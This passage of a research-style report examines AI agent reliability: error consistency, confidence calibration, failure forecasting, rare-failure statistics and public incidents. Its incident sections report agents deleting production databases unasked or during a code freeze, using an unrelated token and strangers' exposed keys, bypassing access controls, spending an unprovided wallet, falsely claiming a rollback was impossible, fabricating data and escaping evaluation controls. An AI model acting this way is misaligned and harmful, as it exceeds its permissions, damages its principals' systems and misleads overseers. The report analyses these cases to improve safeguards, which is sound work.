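The remaining violations were only slightly milder. The researchers gave low, medium and high severity the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and used the worst violation in each case. The average weight was 0.70 for Haiku and 0.60 for GPT-5.5. Both averages lie between medium and high, although the paper describes most violations as low to moderate. GPT-5.5 had so few violations that its average could easily shift with a few more runs. Still, newer models seem to have become safer mainly by breaking rules less often. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that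 behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

### Systematic and random errors

Repeated runs can also show whether an agent makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is zero for an agent that chooses /data/shop in every run, and higher for one that picks a different folder each time.

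The share of error that comes from variance, or randomness between runs, can rise even when the agent improves. Suppose an agent passes a software test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is then 1 − p, of which p(1 − p) is variance, so variance's share is p. If the agent's pass rate rises from 10% to 90%, its error falls from 0.90 to 0.10, but variance's share of that error rises from 10% to 90%, even though the variance is 0.09 in both cases.

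Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on software repair and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. Errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Errors were clearly more random in the longer attempts, although accuracy was similar.

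Longer reasoning may be a symptom of the problem instead of its cause, since a model may reason for longer in runs where it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and errors became slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run could still be a warning sign for operators.

Model size had no consistent effect on whether errors were systematic or random. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more systematic as models grew, while errors on the hardest questions tended to become more random, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards a target. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target before they learned to move towards it consistently.

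Averaging several answers reduces random error but not systematic error. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging ten answers would therefore cut the variance to a tenth, but it would not help with an outdated setup note that misleads the agent every time. Averaging is also impractical for actions such as deleting files on a live server. An operator could instead ask for ten plans and run none of them if they name different folders.

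Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks had clear correct answers, and they believe the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect systematic error to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. The tendency of some agents to keep going after a fault may be an error of that kind. If so, it would recur from run to run, and averaging over runs would not remove it.

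### Whether better models make these measures redundant

A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so a sceptic could argue that consistency needs no separate measure. Princeton's dashboard gives this some support, since the four most accurate agents, with accuracies of 75% to 80%, also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) likewise found less variation with GPT-5.2 than with the weaker GPT-5-mini when agents wrote fast code for graphics chips. However, most of the runs it compared used slightly different versions of the agent, so the variation wasn't due to chance alone.

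Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They expect the gap to remain because researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve. Until it closes, two models with the same accuracy can need very different precautions. An owner whose model always fails on the same tasks can fix those failures or avoid those tasks, but has to guard against failure on every task if the model fails on different ones each time.

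The reply is convincing for present agents, but consistency measures will become less informative as accuracy rises. An agent with a 99% chance of completing each job has a nearly perfect outcome consistency of 0.96 but still fails about ten jobs in 1,000.

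## Whether agents and people can forecast failure

An agent that fails 10 of every 1,000 jobs would cause far less trouble if someone knew in advance which ones it would fail. The warning could come from the agent, its human supervisor, or a second model that examines the task.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose an agent does 100 jobs, succeeds at 80, and states its confidence in each. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so about 80% of the jobs it rates at 80% should succeed. An agent that gives every job 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would not help an engineer with time to check only 20 jobs decide which ones to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any constant forecast that equals the average success rate.

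To choose, the engineer needs confidence scores that separate successes from failures, a property called discrimination. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

The Brier score combines the two qualities. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, squares the difference between the agent's confidence and the result, and averages these squares over all jobs. A lower score is better. The table compares three imaginary agents that each succeed at 80 of 100 jobs.

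| Stated confidence | Average confidence | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every job | 80% | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 90% for 80 jobs (72 succeed), 40% for 20 jobs (8 succeed) | 80% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 99% for every success, 98% for every failure | 98.8% | 1 | 0.19 |

With the agent that gives estimates of 90% or 40%, an engineer who checks the 20 doubtful jobs finds 12 of the 20 failures. Checking 20 jobs at random would find four on average. The agent that gives estimates of 99% or 98% has the worst Brier score. Ranking its estimates would still identify every failure, but an engineer who took 98% at face value would not check any jobs.

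Poor calibration is easier to fix than an inability to distinguish likely successes from likely failures. If an agent tends to fail when its stated confidence is 98%, an operator with enough past results can learn this and correct the number. This correction doesn't help if the agent's stated confidence is 80% on every task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs this kind of correction before it is treated as a probability.

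### Confidence after the task

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench, the customer-service test, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A recent model may therefore estimate its overall success rate well and still fail to pick out the questions it got wrong.

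The improvement on τ-bench started from a low level, and every agent was still severely overconfident there, though the newer Claude models made modest gains. The researchers also tested whether accuracy rose when they set aside the answers with the lowest confidence. On τ-bench, this worked no better than setting aside answers at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. It helped with most models on GAIA, even though confidence had not improved there.

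Faulty tests explain some of the apparent overconfidence. An agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Calibration improved noticeably when the researchers dropped τ-bench's 24 faulty tasks.

They asked for confidence only after the agent had finished, with the record of its work in view. A score given then can help a person decide whether to trust an answer, but it comes too late to prevent a harmful action, such as the web shop's agent deleting the folder.

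The question was also about success, not harm. If the log-file agent had reported 95% confidence that it had cleared the old logs, it would have been right, even when it also deleted the order database.

### Forecasts before and during the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected forecasts at several stages of 100 difficult software repairs. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did the repairs, and for each, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, this forecaster could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, the researchers asked it either to judge whether the finished repair was correct or to look for bugs before judging.

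| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after neutral review | Forecast after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

GPT, Gemini and Claude separated successes from failures slightly better when they made forecasts before starting the work than when they made them after a neutral review of the finished repair. Discrimination was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but it is surprising that seeing the finished repair didn't clearly help.

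Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the early forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting without looking it up. The later reviewer saw tidy code and gave 82%, but the repair failed.

Searching for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount for good repairs as for bad ones, so an operator could have got a better result by correcting its original numbers. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell further for bad repairs, which suggests that the search found real problems, but the sample was too small to be sure. The bug search also cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for the neutral review.

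During the work, falling confidence was a poor warning of failure. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. Its forecasts fell on 97% of tasks, by similar amounts whether the repair went on to succeed or fail. The average must have passed the true success rate of 27% somewhere in the second half, when Claude would have looked well calibrated even though its forecasts had not become better at identifying which repairs would fail. Gemini was an exception, as its discrimination, or ability to separate successes from failures, rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

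In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether agents can predict their own success as they work. Ten model set-ups from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 software repairs with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after the work than after the first step. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

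The Sonnet models' forecasts became more informative for a while, as their confidence rose faster on tasks they would complete than on tasks they would fail. But it kept rising on the failures too, and by the end it distinguished success from failure less well than at the start. It stayed below that starting level until the models reflected on their submitted answers.

The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether Claude's confidence rises or falls during a task. They used different Claude models and tasks, and an agent may judge its own unfinished work differently from an outside reviewer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. But the outside reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study were also overconfident, so commitment can't fully explain the overconfidence. Newer models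 have since replaced those in both experiments and may be less overconfident, given the improvement that Rabanser and colleagues found.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents predicted the score their work would receive and overestimated it on average. More information reduced the error, but more reasoning had almost no effect on it.

### When failure costs the agent something

A forecast helps only if somebody acts on it. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on their own forecasts by offering them a series of nine programming jobs, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the jobs so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per offer. The models saw the result of each job they accepted before deciding on the next.

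All the models continued to predict a success rate above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profit rose. It had not become better at telling likely successes from likely failures, so the gain came mainly from greater caution.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, which suggests that better forecasts would have led to better decisions. However, the researchers switched off the models' written reasoning for this test, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its forecast. A $1 penalty in a game is also very different from losing a database. An agent might decline a bad contract but still run a bad command if nothing in the task prompts it to consider the consequences.

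### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor of agent failure can score well just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tries two software repairs ten times each, succeeding nine times at one and once at the other. A predictor that scores each run only by how often its task fails has a discrimination of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Within either task, its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance, because it gives successful and failed runs the same score.

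The same thing happens on a large scale. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, over 99.93% of the comparisons used to calculate the usual discrimination score were between different tasks or models. In 80,036 programming runs, a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks. Published systems for predicting agents' failures often report overall scores between 0.85 and 0.94.

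Early warnings barely distinguished failed runs from successful ones when the same model repeated the same task. Discrimination scores were between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. In 67,074 runs by one Qwen model, the score stayed near 0.5 for the first 20 turns. For three weaker Llama models, it rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after 20.

Knowing which tasks are hard helps an operator decide what to give the agent, which may be enough if it fails on the same tasks every time. Deciding whether to stop a run requires knowing that that run is going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that early stopping would let an agent solve more tasks with the same amount of computation only if discrimination within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. That threshold is based on the use of computation. A weaker warning could still be worthwhile before an irreversible deletion, because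 a false alarm would delay the work by only a few minutes, while a missed failure could leave a business without its records.

Agents also change their plans, which makes early confidence less informative. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models for their confidence at every step of long research questions. Discrimination averaged 0.85 at the end. None of the signals tested, including those based on the models' word probabilities, exceeded 0.60 halfway through or reached 0.70 at 90% of the way. On one benchmark, agents changed search direction at least once in 87% of runs. In one run, confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four steps before the agent found a better lead and answered correctly.

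Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. That suits research questions, where a bad run wastes only time and computation, but starting again won't recover a database if the agent has deleted the only copy. The 0.85 may partly reflect differences in question difficulty, because the calculation compared runs of different tasks.

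*TRACER* (2026) reports more encouraging results on early warnings. In failed runs by two Gemini models, its risk score typically crossed the alarm threshold within the first 3.3% to 12.5% of the run. This timing has to be read alongside the rate of false alarms in successful runs, because an alarm that sounded at the first step of every run would catch failures even sooner.

### Training an agent to forecast

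Developers can also reward a model for accurate forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to state, at each step, its chance of eventual success. The reward, based on the Brier score, compared each forecast with the attempt's outcome. On household tasks described in text, training cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to under 12 without reducing the success rate.

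The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, the same weakness Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found in other predictors. Simple cues also explained part of the gain. In tests on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and output length did at least as well as the trained confidence in two of three environments.

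A model's internal activity might contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the internal activity of three small open models as they worked with a command line, databases and Python. This worked better than methods based on the models' output. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried a similar approach while holding the task fixed, the early signal was again weak. Customers who use a leading model through a company's online service also usually can't see its internal activity.

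### What people expect

Someone who sets an agent's permissions forecasts how it will behave, usually after watching it do something else. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this kind of generalisation in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

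Seeing a model's answer to one question usually did not change people's expectations about a second, randomly paired question. When it did, the new expectation could be wrong. In one case, people who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. The inference would have been reasonable about a person, because an economist who could make the calculation could almost certainly do basic arithmetic.

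Vafa and colleagues then used a statistical model of these judgements to estimate how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight language models. If people used a model whenever they thought it had at least a 50% chance of being right, their expectations matched GPT-4 best. If they required 99%, GPT-4 came last, because its successes led people to expect too much. The scores at 99% differed very little, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all eight models are now old, so the study is more useful for its account of how people generalise than for its ranking. An engineer who has seen an agent repair difficult code may likewise assume it can find the right log folder.

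Studies of newer systems also find that people are unsure what to expect. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), participants could generally complete two simple tasks with an agent, but they did not know what it would do in response to a request. Some hesitated because they feared excessive results, which the researchers call "prompt gambling". Participants learned what the agent would do mainly by watching it, which is risky when the agent can delete files.

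Explaining a model's weaknesses doesn't always help people predict its failures. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) gave people descriptions of the kinds of question a model tended to get right or wrong. Participants expected the model to fail 16 questions from a set about moral scenarios before the lesson, and only three afterwards. They had learned that the model did well on questions about sociology, and may have wrongly applied this to the moral ones.

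These studies used questions and simple errands. They don't measure how well experienced administrators can predict which command an agent will get wrong on a server they know. Such administrators might do much better, as the colleague who knew about the outdated setup note would have.

### Forecasts from a second model

Researchers have also built assessors, which are models that predict whether another model will succeed at a task without running that model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes one that rates each task on 18 kinds of demand and on how hard the answer is to guess, then uses those ratings to estimate the chance of success. *PredictaBoard* (2025) scores language models and assessors in pairs, so a developer can improve a pair by making the model easier to predict or by making the assessor better.

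Assessors can forecast failure before an agent starts a task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite one by Ge and colleagues that reached a discrimination score of 0.84 on software repairs it had not seen, and 0.79 when given only the problem description. However, it predicts which tasks are hard and would give the same forecast for every run of a task.

Asking another general-purpose model for its opinion is simpler, but it may share the agent's optimism. Kaddour and colleagues tried this on 25 tasks. GPT appeared to favour its own repairs, giving them a 74% chance of success on average and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave GPT's repairs 91% and its own 72%. Both overestimated the other's work. GPT's forecasts for Gemini's repairs had a discrimination of 0.39, which is worse than chance, though 25 tasks are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that figure.

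Agreement between models was not a reliable sign that they were right, either. Before the work began, all three models in the main experiment gave the same prediction about a repair's success in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. They usually agreed because they expected almost every repair to succeed. When they searched finished repairs for bugs, they agreed in only 44% of cases but were right in 38% of those.

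### Failures too rare to appear in a test

An operator may care less about everyday failures than about the one run in many thousands that destroys a database. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without such a failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate, p, is the rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

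The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the clean record doesn't establish that. If each failure cost $50,000, a 0.3% rate would mean an expected loss of $150 per run.

The bound shrinks slowly because it is roughly three divided by the number of runs without a failure. Reducing it to one in a million takes about three million such runs. At 1,000 runs a day, that would take more than eight years, and the agent's developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

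The runs must also be independent samples of the work the agent will do. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 20 repetitions on each of 50 servers, and the result depends entirely on the server. The test then contains only 50 independent results, and the upper bound is 5.8%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small test to estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the behaviour, even if it never appears. The method then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the behaviour across many more prompts. Suppose the riskiest tenth of tasks each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing a bad deletion, the riskiest hundredth at least one in 100,000, and the riskiest thousandth at least one in 10,000. If the trend continued, one task in 100,000 would have at least a 1% chance, and an operator with millions of tasks should expect some of these.

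This extrapolation relies on the trend continuing beyond the tested tasks. It can miss a separate cause, such as a backup disk that is attached to only a few servers. The individual probabilities are also harder to estimate for agents, because whether an agent deletes the wrong folder depends on the files it finds and the results of its earlier commands, as well as on the model.

A test result applies to the system and conditions tested. A new model may make different mistakes, a harness update may add a "run as administrator" tool, and a company may move its backups. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical method for calculating failure rates doesn't yet fit agents, because it assumes a fixed range of tasks, a fixed environment and a single definition of failure.

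A small change in the work can weaken the bound considerably. Suppose 99% of an agent's new jobs resemble those in the 1,000 clean runs, and 1% are of a kind that wasn't tested. The test puts no limit on the failure rate of the unfamiliar jobs, so all of them could fail. The upper bound for the whole workload then rises from 0.3% to about 1.3%, or 13,000 failures in a million runs.

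## Incident reports of agents that damaged real systems

Agents in everyday use do so many jobs that they have some failures too rare to appear in a test. A few of these failures become public because an owner posts about the loss, an employee talks to a journalist, or a developer discloses what its model did. The people who describe them often have a stake in who is blamed.

There is enough public detail to reconstruct four cases at least in part. In each, an agent could change a production system, meaning the live one that people use, as opposed to a development or staging system for building and testing.

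### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of a forum for the business-software industry, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes the task as building a front end, the part users see, for a database of business contacts. Lemkin worked with the agent for nine days, then told it to freeze the code, which meant making no more changes.

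The agent deleted the database despite the freeze. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to The Greek Courier (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". It is unclear how the agent represented the database when it deleted the data, but it did not need a stronger account or somebody else's password, because its normal access already included the live data. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, so it worked only if the model followed it.

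The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried a rollback, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up data that he could still recover.

The agent rated the damage at 95 out of 100 in its own report and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. It also developed a planning-only mode that, according to Fortune (2025), lets users work with the agent without risking live code.

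### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's staging system. The founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent destroyed the company's production data.

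The agent found that some credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It used an API token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know that the token could also delete storage. The agent deleted the production database with one call, which took nine seconds.

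The agent later said it had wrongly believed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, even in staging. As in the experiments with injected faults, the agent responded to an ordinary obstacle by using stronger permissions. PocketOS had not meant to give it the token that granted them, but the agent could read the file that contained the token.

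Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all, so each had full power over the account. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, since Abdelwahab lists no token that can only change web addresses, which is what Crane needed. A token limited to the production project might still have allowed the deletion.

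Crane and Abdelwahab also give different accounts of the backups. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway had stored the backups in the same volume, so they had been deleted too, and that the newest usable copy was three months old. The company restored that copy. People were arriving to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent Saturday helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, and that Railway then recovered all the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane also says the data is back. So the three months of reservations were not permanently lost, and the lasting damage was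 the disruption and a great deal of emergency work.

Railway gave users who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Agents tend to use the API, and Railway has since added the delay there.

Recovery also depended on how the agent had deleted the data. In a later support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer who had removed a set of tables with a database command asked for the same recovery. The customer was told that the cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume and Railway keeps safeguards against that. Damage from an agent that emptied the tables but left the volume in place might therefore have been harder to undo.

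### Claude Opus 5, July 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells a case that a developer described on Reddit. While reworking a personal website that compared software tools, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database. The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems in the content and the schema (the structure of the tables).

The project used Prisma, a tool that stores each change to a database's structure in a file called a migration. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of the structure. The command uses a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds by replaying the migrations. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated folder of migrations.

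All 22 tables were affected. The site lost its users, reviews, nearly 130 entries about tools, and other content. Two tables disappeared because the outdated migrations did not include them. As in the log-file example, an old project file made the result worse, though here the agent's own mistake came first.

The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy, as Antipov interprets it. Or it may have identified the database correctly but not accounted for the fact that Prisma empties the shadow database. A clear label on the live database would help only with the first mistake. A filter that looked for words such as "delete" would have missed the command in either case, because its name suggests a harmless comparison.

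The agent did not escalate its privileges, since the developer had deliberately granted the access. It stopped after a few minutes, checked for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other sources supplied most of the missing data, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site. The agent's report of the damage was prompt and correct, unlike the Replit agent's claim about the rollback.

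### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

The cause of the fourth case is disputed. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let its coding agent, Kiro, change a system customers use to examine their cloud costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said such tools had the same permissions as the person running them. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which the company normally required.

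Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "not AI". It said that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon had earlier told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

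The accounts conflict less than the headlines do, because Amazon does not appear to deny that Kiro made the change. It told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Neither side has published the agent's instructions, its log or any report it gave the engineers. The agent might have mistaken the live environment for a disposable one, or it might have chosen a workable repair and underestimated how long rebuilding would take. The second would be an error of judgement that involved no false belief about which system the agent was changing.

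The two sides also disagree about whether there was another outage. Employees described an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the other disruption did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the other disruption hit an internal system outside AWS, but Amazon has not explained the difference.

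### Separating the agent's error from the conditions around it

In all four cases, the loss depended on several failures at once. The table separates them.

| Case | Agent's error | Permission | Missing check | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleted data during a freeze, then said recovery was impossible | Development agent could change live data | Nothing enforced the freeze | Rollback worked |
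| PocketOS | Deleted a volume unasked, without checking what it held | Token for web addresses could delete storage | API deleted at once, without confirmation | Provider's off-site copy worked after days of disruption |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gave a live database to a command that empties it | Developer granted direct access to live data | No approval before the command ran | Backups worked only in part |
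| Amazon | Reportedly chose to delete and recreate a live environment | Engineer's role was broader than expected | No second person's approval | Service returned after 13 hours |

PocketOS would have kept its database if the agent had asked before deleting it, if the token had allowed only changes to web addresses, or if the API had delayed the deletion. The loss happened only because all three safeguards were missing, so calling the absence of any one "the cause" is partly a choice about whom to hold responsible. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while Railway, in its statement, puts more weight on the agent and the scope of the token.

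The same applies to Amazon's claim of user error. A role with such broad permissions would have let any tool or person delete the environment, as the company says, but this does not show that all of them were equally likely to do so. A script that changes one setting every night can have excessive permissions for years without using them. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

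After three of the incidents, companies changed the systems and procedures around the agent. Replit separated its databases, Railway delayed deletions and Amazon required peer review. These changes are weak evidence about what mattered most in the incidents, since Railway controls its own API but not the model that a customer's agent uses. They do suggest that each company found a gap it could close without waiting for a more reliable model.

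A senior employee told the Financial Times that Amazon's outages were "entirely foreseeable". That is believable for the type of failure, since anyone who knew about the wide permissions and the missing approval could have predicted that an agent might eventually delete something important. It doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted which task would go wrong. Crane could not have foreseen even the type of failure, because he did not know what the token could do.

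### Other reported deletions

Several shorter reports from 2026 describe similar mistakes, but with less detail about the permissions and commands. In August, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's files, for a temporary copy during a routine backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, it deleted everything there while trying to undo an earlier error and replied, "Sorry, typo". If the account is right, the attempted repair caused nearly all the harm.

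In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes this to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. If a program follows such a link while deleting a folder, it can remove files stored elsewhere, even when the agent named the correct folder.

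In October, an unsupervised agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a Swedish television series weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says the agent had access to the production server, the backup failed and months of work were lost. If that is accurate, the loss was more lasting than at PocketOS mainly because no other copy survived.

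### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI has published reports of incidents involving its own models, many of them during training or testing. It set up a disclosures page after models under evaluation escaped their intended controls in July 2026 and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a service for sharing AI models. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) counts 19 cases on the page as of 16 October, most of which happened in May or June.

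Agents in these cases used unauthorised access to get past obstacles more often than they deleted data, which happened in few cases. In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, a government website refused a model's request, and the model then bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided and spent money from it to complete a task. In a third case, also marked as critical, a model looking up public data entered an organisation's internal systems and changed them.

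The first set of disclosures includes a case of error escalation over several steps. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that a model answering a routine question searched public code on GitHub for exposed API keys, attempted to use disposable email accounts and finally made up the earnings data it had failed to find. The user could have received false figures without knowing that the model had also used strangers' credentials.

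Training may have encouraged some of this persistence. In the hospital case, a second model graded the research and marked some of the answers correct despite the bypass. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a scoring program misses successful cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely to recur. Bengio was discussing the Hugging Face breach, and the published hospital report does not establish that the grades changed the model's behaviour. But a model might learn in this way to treat a refusal as another obstacle to get around.

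Other cases in the series involve models that tried to mislead the people or software checking their work.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because the company lacked sufficient security controls and its models had improved faster than it expected. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. This removes their access whether or not they have become less likely to misuse it.

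### The Medicare portal and late discovery

The best-documented of these breaches involved a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Officials wrote most of these messages as events unfolded, which makes them unusually good evidence.

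An internal OpenAI agent, running without the public models' usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal. It found a flaw that let it run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It then read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

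OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". They emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency did not notice the message until the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

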